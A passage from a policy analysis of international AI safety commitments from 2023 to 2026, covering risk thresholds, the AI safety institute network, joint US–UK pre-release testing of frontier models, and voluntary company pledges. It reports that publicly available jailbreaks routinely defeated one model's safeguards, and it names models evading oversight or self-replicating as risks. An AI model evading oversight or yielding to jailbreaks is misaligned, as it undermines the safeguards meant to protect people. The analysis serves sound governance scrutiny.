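The ministers wrote that they "plan" to act on thresholds, a weaker verb than they used elsewhere in the same statement. They wrote "we are committed" four times, about access to AI resources for small firms and others, support for researchers, AI education, and advances in AI technologies, but never in the section on safety. They wrote "we resolve" about future scientific reports on AI risk.

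W3 still does better on the five questions than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. It concerns catastrophic risk, calls for a document, and sets a date, but it gives no one the job of checking. Strictly, it falls just short of a commitment. But an outsider could check in February 2025 whether the proposals existed, and there was no such definite way to check the G20's promise to encourage discussion.

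### How "identify" became "set"

Officials described the statement in firmer terms than its text used. The UK government's press release said that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that they would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". A minister told the UK Parliament that countries had "agreed to set thresholds". By the summer, the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* said that 27 countries had "committed to setting" thresholds.

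A committee of scientists could identify a threshold by finding where the danger begins, but setting one means deciding what to allow, which only a government can do with any force. The word "shared" was also new. Under W3, each of the 28 signatories could have made a different proposal.

Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* went further in its headline, though the article noted that the statement "lacked specificity". The only person in the article who spoke of "red lines" was Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and she was commenting on safety pledges companies had made the day before. Schuett and colleagues use "red line" to mean a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards surround it. W3 concerns risks that are severe "absent appropriate mitigations", so a developer could still sell a model above the threshold after adding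 enough safeguards.

Some accounts were more careful. The law firm Freshfields told its clients that the signatories had "set the ambition" to develop thresholds, and The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) reported only that countries had agreed to work together against severe risks. The governments announced an aim with a date and then missed it. That is a milder failing than breaking a promise to set limits, which is what anyone who relied on the British account would later conclude they had done.

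### From a test result to a decision

The word "threshold" can mean several things. A *risk threshold*, as Schuett and colleagues define it, is a level of probability and severity of harm. A *capability threshold* pairs a model capability with the safeguards that would be adequate once a model has it. A *training compute threshold* is an amount of computation used to train a model. W3 called for a level of risk and a set of capabilities but did not mention compute.

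In *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, Eva Behrens and Bengüsu Özcan of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposed that countries agree in Paris on interim thresholds and update them as the science improved. The triggers would be a model's ability to help with biological synthesis, to replicate itself, or to alter and improve its own code, combined with a limit on training compute. Each country would create a regulator by the end of 2025 to apply international standards. They argued that imperfect thresholds were better than none while research continued, and that regulators in radiology and food safety already rely on expert consensus where experimental data are limited.

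CFG named capabilities to look for and a body to respond, but it did not specify a level of risk that governments would tolerate. The following example shows what such a level would do. All of its figures except the first are illustrative.

1. **Trigger.** A developer trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. This doesn't show that the model is dangerous, only that someone should test it. As *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* explains, governments often learn what a model can do only after training, so they use compute as an early stand-in for capability.
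2. **Measured capability.** Testers ask volunteers with some training in biology to attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon. Of those who have only the internet, 10% succeed. Of those who also have the model, 50% succeed, a fivefold improvement.
3. **Tolerance level.** Governments have agreed that no model may add more than a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills over a thousand people. Analysts estimate that 100 people a year would attempt one and that each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. They assume that the fivefold improvement carries over from the laboratory task to a real attack.
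4. **Required response.** The regulator compares the added risk with the tolerance and refuses a licence until the developer's safeguards close the gap.

| Situation | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|
| No model | 100 × 1/100,000 = 0.001 |
| Model without safeguards | 100 × 5/100,000 = 0.005 |
| Added by the model | 0.004 |
| Most that governments will tolerate | 0.001 |
| Added if safeguards stop half of the attackers from getting help | 0.002 |
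| Added if safeguards stop 90% of them | 0.0004 |

Without safeguards, the model adds four times the tolerated risk, which is what "severe absent appropriate mitigations" would mean in practice. The developer can release it with safeguards that stop 90% of would-be attackers, but not with safeguards that stop only half. By the same arithmetic, any model that more than doubles an attacker's chance of success exceeds the tolerance unless it has safeguards, so future testers could use a doubling as the capability threshold.

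The third step is the weakest, because nobody has good data on how many people would attempt an attack. If 1,000 people a year would try instead of 100, the added risk is 0.04, and the safeguards have to stop 97.5% of them instead of 75%. Risk is much easier to estimate in aviation, because aircraft do one job and have a long accident record, while frontier models are new and have many uses. According to OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

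The OECD surveyed 166 experts in the autumn of 2024, using a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (0.00), but they agreed that it should lead to further scrutiny first (1.49). They also agreed that companies might play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44), as the developer in the example could do by choosing the lower estimate of attackers.

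### Nine months of work, some of it American

The American work closest to the Seoul pledge was a set of voluntary guidelines on misuse. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024. The institute advised developers to list the ways malicious actors might misuse a model and to define a risk threshold for each, considering how far the model might cut the cost of an attack or increase the number of people able to carry one out. It also advised developers to adjust or halt further development if the risk of model theft exceeded their threshold.

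That resembles the worked example, except that the developer chooses how much risk to tolerate. The draft asks for the level of misuse risk "which the organization considers unacceptable", so a company that tolerated ten times as much risk as its competitors could have followed the advice fully.

Schuett, Williams and colleagues responded to the draft in a paper that borrows its title, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They objected that risk estimates were still too unreliable for deciding whether a company should release a model. They wanted developers to use risk thresholds mainly as a guide for setting capability thresholds, which testers can check more reliably. They also suggested that NIST could eventually define some dangerous capabilities itself, perhaps in a later version.

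The institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. In NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the practice that first included advice to define a threshold for each threat no longer does so. The draft instead advises developers to match a model's expected capabilities to suitable safeguards, in light of "organizational risk tolerances". This is closer to what the critics had asked for and is probably better engineering advice, but each organisation still decides how much risk to accept. The guidelines also cover only deliberate misuse, not the second Seoul danger, a model that evades oversight on its own.

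The second draft also could not have been a finished American proposal at the Paris summit in February, because NIST (2025) accepted comments on it until 15 March, more than a month later.

The collaboration that W3 described took place mostly at the OECD. Its public consultation ran from late July to 1 October 2024 and drew 45 participants. For the survey, the OECD invited 379 experts from government, business, academia and civil society. Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold (1.56). They rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and, more mildly, letting governments alone do so (−0.42). They preferred panels of companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people. The consultation and survey were useful groundwork, but they gathered views on thresholds in general and did not propose any.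 The full results came out in August 2025, six months after the summit.

Meanwhile, France was preparing a different kind of meeting. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists three main objectives: wide access to safe and reliable AI, AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance. Safety came under the theme of trust, which, according to Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, aimed to strengthen trust on the basis of "an objective scientific consensus on safety and security issues". In the AI Action Summit press kit, Guillaume Poupard, the envoy for that theme, called for open technical solutions and common standards. Severe-risk thresholds would have fitted under common standards, but someone would have had to ask for their inclusion.

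Participants could have taken up the thresholds while preparing for the Paris summit. According to IEU Monitoring (2025), representatives of some 40 countries and international institutions sat on the summit's steering committee, which met five times, and over 700 people took part in working groups from the summer of 2024. CFG and another think tank, CNAS (2024), urged the summit to address thresholds, though CNAS meant a narrower kind, for deciding which models need tests before release.

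On 7 February 2025, three days before the main summit, the OECD and Britain's AI institute held a two-hour panel discussion on thresholds at an engineering school in Palaiseau, outside Paris. The programme in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) mentions the "ambition" from Seoul and lists speakers from the EU's AI Office, the British institute, Google DeepMind, Meta and the OECD's nuclear agency. No speaker came from the US government. Participants discussed how hard it was to copy the precise limits used in aviation and nuclear power. Some answered that nuclear power had also been new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

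The OECD's account of the event ends with open questions, including what actions should follow "if thresholds are crossed". The organisers thought the discussions had "started this urgent process", though it was supposed to have produced something by then. No government, American or otherwise, appears to have proposed a threshold before or during the summit.

In the Paris declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), leaders praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but did not take up the unfinished work on thresholds. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* criticized the summit for ignoring the promises on thresholds "entirely". This is true of the leaders but overlooks the panel in Palaiseau.

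### Who let it lapse?

The Trump administration probably deserves the least blame of any government involved for the lack of a threshold proposal by the Paris summit, although it refused to sign the declaration there. Trump took office three weeks before the summit opened on 10 February. Biden was president for 243 of the 264 days between the Seoul statement and the opening, and a proposal would have needed to circulate by the autumn for 28 signatories to consider it in time. The new administration did not inherit a nearly finished proposal that it could have rescued.

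The case against France is stronger. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet describe banners in the summit hall reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and a programme that left out follow-up with the companies that had made safety pledges in Seoul. The hosts plainly did not want severe risk to dominate the summit. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* had warned that the wider agenda risked diluting the original focus, though it also saw value in including countries such as India. France had signed the Seoul statement, so it was neglecting its own stated plan.

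France is not solely to blame, however, because the Seoul pledge did not depend on the French agenda. The summit served only as a deadline. The signatories aimed to develop proposals "in advance of" Paris, and any of them could have sent the others a paper without presenting it at the summit. The change of emphasis was also no surprise in February, since preparations had been under way since the summer.

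Britain did more than most countries to keep the thresholds under discussion, and its institute helped organise the only session on them. Donelan had promised that the UK would "play the leading role", but her government lost power six weeks later.

The task was hard enough to justify not adopting thresholds within nine months, but not to excuse proposing none. The survey's respondents agreed that reliable methods for estimating the risks did not exist, and a bad threshold backed by 28 governments could have done real damage, either by blocking harmless models or by giving dangerous ones official approval. But W3 called only for proposals, and two researchers at CFG wrote a reasonable starting point in six pages.

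Most of the responsibility therefore lies with the signatory governments in office during 2024, and the Biden administration's share is large. It had jurisdiction over the leading American developers and an institute already working on the problem, but its own draft guidelines left companies to set the actual threshold. France made the lapse easy to overlook, as did the pledge's wording, which made no one in particular responsible for the first draft.

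### Thresholds since Paris

In August 2025, the thresholds in government rules were still based on computing power. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which then face extra duties. The American threshold of 10^26 ended when Biden's executive order was revoked. Both figures predate the Seoul statement, so neither resulted from it. They identify models that need closer scrutiny, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model would help someone make a weapon. The experts in the OECD survey agreed, at 1.20, that governments should not use compute alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

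Some developers had published their own capability thresholds by then, but a company can revise its thresholds at any time. Schuett and colleagues, reviewing the field 15 months after Seoul, wrote that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate and how they should be set". They cite no government that had specified a level of risk or a dangerous capability of the kind the ministers had planned to identify.

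## Government testing of frontier models

Governments got further with testing frontier models than with deciding how much risk to tolerate from them. Under the plan that took shape in 2024, each participating country would have a public institute with its own engineers and scientists. When a company was about to release a new model, the institute would get access to it, preferably before the public did and with the safeguards turned down, because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to explain how to make one. The testers would use methods that colleagues abroad also accepted, since small differences in set-up can change a score. Institutes in two or more countries could test the same model, check each other's results and divide the work. They would then share their findings with the company, which could fix problems, and with other governments, which would not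 need to repeat the tests.

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the institutes to the US agency that crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. Most carmakers take part willingly because safety helps sell cars, and CSIS's analysts hoped that AI companies would one day advertise that their models had passed government tests. Common testing methods would also save companies the expense of proving a model safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions. But the analysts warned that cooperation takes staff time, and they urged the institutes to settle on clear goals.

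### From a pair of institutes to a network

The United States and Britain announced their AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit, where governments resolved to support research on frontier safety. On 1 April 2024 the two countries signed a memorandum of understanding. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* says that the institutes would "work seamlessly" and that the agreement followed through on commitments made at Bletchley.

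The memorandum's terms were more modest. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the partners "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluating models, do research together, explore staff exchanges, and share information as far as national laws and contracts allow. The contractual limit mattered because a company can attach conditions when it lets a government see an unreleased model. The partners also intended to "perform at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". This would be a commitment in the strict sense if it had a deadline and a firmer verb than "intend".

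Seven weeks later, leaders at the Seoul summit agreed to the annex on safety science, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They said they intended to coordinate their efforts, define priorities and "report progress", but not to whom they would report. CSIS noted that they had set no specific goals or mechanisms for cooperation between the institutes.

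At the same summit, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced the Network's launch, and its members spent the next six months working out what it would do. The initial members included Kenya, which had not signed the Seoul text, but not Germany or Italy, which had.

In August 2024 the American institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models for testing before and after release. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute said it would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, told CSIS that all the leading frontier developers had made "commitments"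 to work with the institute on tests, but formal agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came only in May 2026, under the next president.

### What the launch delivered

The Network met for the first time in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the American institute as chair. In the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), its members called it a "forum" and themselves "technical organisations". They said they would work on research, testing methods, common ways of interpreting test results, and wider participation. None of them agreed to accept another member's findings or to test any particular model.

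The money announced at the launch was for research on synthetic content, which means text, images, audio and video made by AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce mentioned child sexual abuse material, fraud and impersonation as the main dangers. It put the total at more than $11 million, from six sources:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
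| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The six sources' contributions add up to $11.27 million, counting a single year of the Korean and Australian money. USAID set aside the American third for safe and responsible AI in its partner countries generally, "including" research on synthetic content. Faked sexual images and voice-cloning fraud do terrible damage to their victims, but they are near-term harms, and none of the six sources was paying specifically for research on weapons or loss of control. The AI Safety Fund came closest, with money for safeguards that reduce "risks to security and public safety" from what models produce.

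The Network also reported its first joint test, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already made public, for general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false additions to a text that a model is supposed to stick to. None of these tests measured whether the model could help build a weapon.

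The pilot tested whether institutes in different countries could get comparable results. The institutes found that small differences in method, and in how testers optimised the model, could affect the scores. It was sensible to start with harmless questions, and the Network planned broader joint tests before the Paris summit in February 2025. The pilot also fulfilled the only quantified commitment in the US–UK memorandum, since the two institutes had now jointly tested a publicly accessible model, though the test had little to do with catastrophic risk.

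### Six qualities and a free hand

At the launch, the members also agreed that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Most of these qualities would suit an assessment of almost any technology, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) links "actionable" to risk tolerance levels set in advance.

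Six months earlier, ministers in Seoul had planned to develop proposals for such thresholds, but the institutes did not suggest any. They wrote that the Network was "committed" to building on the six qualities, but that individual members "retain flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt" risk assessments. A member could therefore assess no models at all and still meet this commitment.

On the same day, the American government announced a separate body to study dangerous capabilities, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. It brought together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, they would study AI models in relation to nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical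 infrastructure and conventional military power. The list covers almost all the main catastrophic risks but omits loss of control. The institute that chaired the Network also chaired TRAINS, but no other member of the Network had a seat on it.

Keeping this work separate made sense because a tester may need classified facts to judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is correct. A detailed report on what a model gets right could also help an attacker, and few governments would share such material with nine partners. But the separation meant that the Network could do little about the dangers for which the Bletchley governments had wanted international cooperation.

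The Network also had no members from China. TIME, reporting from San Francisco, called that absence notable. It added that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had announced a model that same day that experts thought was the first to rival OpenAI's new reasoning model, o1. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, told the meeting in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not write the "rules of the road".

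### Two models tested before release

The United States and Britain went beyond what their memorandum called for. In the autumn of 2024, their institutes tested two leading models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before their public release.

Both exercises covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. In the Sonnet exercise, the institutes also tested the safeguards meant to stop the model from answering dangerous requests. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two discussed methods and results. In many tasks the model worked as an agent, meaning it could run commands on an isolated computer, see what happened and try again.

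The table gives the main scores, with those of the best comparison model in brackets.

| Test | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| Improving an AI model, where 100% is the best that humans have managed | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
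| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Many of these differences are tiny. On the American hacking test, a score of 32.5% means solving 13 of 40 challenges, and 35% means solving 14. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reported that o1 solved every challenge its rivals did plus three more in cryptography, and that its performance was otherwise largely on a par with theirs.

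The scores also show why the institutes needed to work on their methods. Sonnet scored 57% at improving AI models in the November results. The testers used it as one of their comparison models in December, but the best comparison score on that test was 49%, so they had either changed something or left Sonnet out. The table takes o1's score on the British apprentice tasks from the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The institutes' online summary gives 36%.

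The biology results are the hardest to interpret. The American testers used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, such as how to interpret a DNA sequence. On its own, Sonnet did much worse than human experts on most of them. When the testers gave it specialist software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. That is worrying if the user is a competent biologist with bad intentions, but the questions were about ordinary research, and nobody measured how much the model would improve an attacker's chances of success. The British institute withheld its biology findings on both models.

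US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse) defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most of the American tests. The British testers, who also used their own jailbreaks, could "routinely" get round the safeguards. Both institutes added that other companies' models had the same weakness and that a developer may have other defences against misuse.

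### What the companies had to do with the results

The agreements did not require anyone to act on the test results. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) had access to each model for a limited period and gave their findings to the company before it released the model. They could not delay or forbid a release, and they deliberately avoided approving one. Their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), opens with a warning not to read the results as an indication of whether any system is "safe or appropriate for release". They repeated the warning for o1, which they tested without some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version.

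Anthropic released Sonnet on 22 October, four weeks before the institutes published their results. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the results followed on 18 December. The institutes mention no change or delay to either model in their summaries. OpenAI mentioned in its safety report on o1 that the two governments had tested the model, but did not include their results.

Raimondo told the San Francisco meeting that "we can't release models that are going to endanger people," according to TIME, but her department had no power to stop a company from releasing such models. At the same event, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that tests of advanced models should be mandatory, though governments would have to be careful how they went about it.

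Even so, the joint tests were much closer than the Network to real international work on catastrophic risk in 2024. They examined the most capable models of the time, before release, for skills that matter to someone planning an attack. Specialists from American intelligence, cybersecurity, homeland-security and health agencies helped the institute test o1, and most came from agencies that had joined TRAINS. The AI-development tests were also somewhat relevant to loss of control, because a model that can improve other models could speed up progress beyond what people can supervise. However, neither exercise tested whether a model would try to evade oversight, which was the second danger in the Seoul ministerial statement.

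The Network's first meeting is not enough reason to dismiss it, since ten institutes with very different budgets were just beginning to work together, and comparable methods are useful. But the Network chose its subjects deliberately, and the funding went to a problem other than catastrophic risk.

The joint tests are also weaker evidence of an international commitment than they appear. The US–UK memorandum mentioned joint testing only of a publicly accessible model. The institutes got access to Sonnet and o1 through voluntary agreements with the companies, and either government could have ended such tests at any time without breaking a promise to the other. The most valuable part of the record was therefore something the United States did without having promised to.

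### The Network loses "safety" from its name

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* still listed the United States, the network's first chair, as a member. The new name, which leaves out "Safety", suited more than just the United States, since Britain's own institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name.

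The Network's work since then has been almost entirely about method. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists what the members agreed on. Evaluators should state what they are testing for, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check their results for errors, and consider different languages and cultures. The members had not agreed on whether testers should use a "risk model", an account of how what they measure could lead to real-world harm. Some attendees correctly pointed out that many evaluations do not measure risk at all, but this shows how far the Network was from deciding which test results would make a model too dangerous.

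Later in 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, for outside organisations that evaluate models. It covers how to choose a benchmark, how to make results comparable, and how to get a model's best performance so that evaluators don't underestimate it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance builds most notably on a NIST publication, so the United States still had technical influence after it stopped chairing the group.

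Individual members also published advice. The Canadian institute argued for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive details, such as test questions on biological or nuclear hazards. The need to protect such information had also kept TRAINS separate. The French member advised evaluators with little money to ask first what decision a test would inform. No member had committed itself to making such a decision when the Network began, and the guidance does not add that commitment.

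### The American institute under Trump

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors. Its other task, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, was a strange one for an organisation that had chaired an international safety network six months earlier.

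Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the announcement as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The article came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied Congress to establish the institute permanently in law and so had reason to stress continuity. Carvao's *Renaming US AI Safety Institute* (2025) interpreted the change as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

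MacKenzie was closer to the truth about the testing of dangerous capabilities. Biology and hacking, two of the main subjects of the 2024 tests, remained on the list of subjects to test. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to evaluations before release, and that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the new administration's instructions. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, and testers could work in classified settings. TRAINS was still running. Most of the 40 evaluations probably took place after Biden left office, since the institute had published only two joint pre-release tests with Britain during his term, though it may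 have done others in private.

Some cooperation with Britain also continued. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company let government testers try prototypes of its safeguards before they went live. This gave the testers a chance to influence the product, which the published record does not show for Sonnet or o1.

In June 2026, Trump added a second, more secretive channel with Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified assessment of what frontier models can do in cybersecurity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days of access before selected "trusted partners" get them, though participation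 is voluntary.

This is a capability threshold set by a government, of the kind the Seoul ministers had planned to identify two years earlier. But the United States set it alone, it covers a danger the ministers had left out of their statement, and outsiders cannot find out what the threshold is. Crossing it also does not require the developer to make the model safer. The Federation objected to giving one official the power to both write and apply the standard, and proposed that government-funded research centres check the work.

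The White House completed the details of voluntary tests for AI models' hacking abilities in August 2026, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not published the details by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Carvao's worry about public accountability now looks stronger. By November 2026 the former safety institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November 2024 anyone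 could read the American finding that well-known jailbreaks defeated most of Sonnet's built-in safeguards. Two years later the government has access to more companies' models, but the public learns less about what its testers find.

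## Company safety pledges as an instrument of diplomacy

The government institutes could test unreleased models only with developers' permission, and much of the Biden administration's AI diplomacy also depended on companies' consent. In 2023 and 2024, governments obtained or drafted three sets of voluntary safety promises for AI companies: the White House commitments, the G7 code of conduct, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. These include the firmest language on catastrophic risk in the record, including a promise not to build a model whose dangers the developer cannot contain.

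These promises came from companies, so they don't count as American commitments on the second of the five questions. But a government can pursue a policy by persuading others to make promises, and some of these companies' promises were specific enough for researchers to grade.

### The White House list goes abroad

On 21 July 2023, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models, share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply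 AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The first commitment covers the catastrophic risks. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to test all major public releases, with help from independent experts, and to give "significant attention" to a list of dangers. The list begins with "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as the ways a model could "lower barriers to entry" for developing weapons. It then covers hacking, control of physical systems, and models' ability to "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'", and ends with societal risks such as bias.

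That list is specific enough for a tester to work from, unlike the Bletchley paragraph of November 2023. But the companies promised only to test, and they specified no result that would stop a release. A company that found its model useful to a weapon-maker and released it anyway would have kept the testing commitment, though it would have had trouble reconciling the release with its broader promise to make products safe first.

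The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for the September signatories, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best one. Without this change, a company like Adobe might never have built a model that the commitments covered.

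The administration presented the commitments as a first step. The July announcement, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) summarises, mentioned an executive order in preparation and plans for bipartisan legislation. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the administration as moving "urgently on regulatory action". The companies intended to keep to the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The executive order came in October 2023, but the legislation did not, so the commitments lasted beyond their intended temporary role. Revoking the order did not cancel them.

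The G7 code of conduct, which leaders welcomed on 30 October 2023, repeats much of the White House list. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide to the G7 documents, lists the code's 11 actions. Eight roughly match the eight White House commitments, and the other three concern corporate governance, technical standards and safeguards on data. The code's section on dangers is even closer to the White House text. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* quotes the code's warning about models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models", which repeats the White House phrase and adds to it. The G7 also added nuclear weapons to the chemical, biological and radiological weapons on the White House list.

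Inflection AI wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on the July commitments and ensured that they would operate globally. Inflection had signed those commitments and had an obvious interest in foreign rivals following the same rules, but the similar wording of the two texts supports its claim that one built on the other. In a little over three months, the Biden administration's agreement with seven American companies had become the shared advice of the G7 governments.

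The code was weaker than its precursor because no company had to sign it. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, describes itself as "voluntary guidance" and refers to organisations that "may endorse" it. The G7 leaders welcomed the code and promised to review and update it (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2023). Their digital ministers endorsed it again on 1 December, as part of what Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the Comprehensive Framework. The governments had thus approved the code twice in five weeks, but all 11 of its actions were for developers to carry out.

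At first nobody monitored the code. In February 2025, after Biden had left office, the OECD opened a voluntary scheme for developers to report how they follow it, and 20 organisations had done so by that September. Outsiders can compare the reports, which are the organisations' own accounts of their practices rather than inspections.

### Seoul adds a rule for stopping

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had accepted. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which includes a paragraph of "current best practices". That paragraph condenses the White House's eight commitments and keeps their order, from testing and information sharing to addressing the world's greatest challenges. Companies based in France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and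 China had accepted a list that the White House first published ten months earlier.

The rest of the text was new, and much stronger on catastrophic risk. Before the next summit, in France, each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. In it, the company would set thresholds at which those risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it would keep a model below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds.

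The companies' pledge is the only promise in the Biden-era texts to stop building something because it is too dangerous. It came with a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had published its framework. If governments had made the same promise about models in their own countries, it would have been a serious international commitment.

Each company chooses its own threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The text calls for input from home governments, but only "as appropriate". The thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements", but the ministers who said the next day that they planned to propose severe-risk thresholds never did so, which left the companies without an international threshold to follow. A company may change its approach to any of the eight numbered commitments, including the one on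 stopping, if it publicly explains why.

No government or institute was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. The companies promised "public transparency" on how they carried them out, except for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, and said they would share more detail with trusted actors, including governments. It is hard to establish whether they shared that detail in private.

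### Who published a framework?

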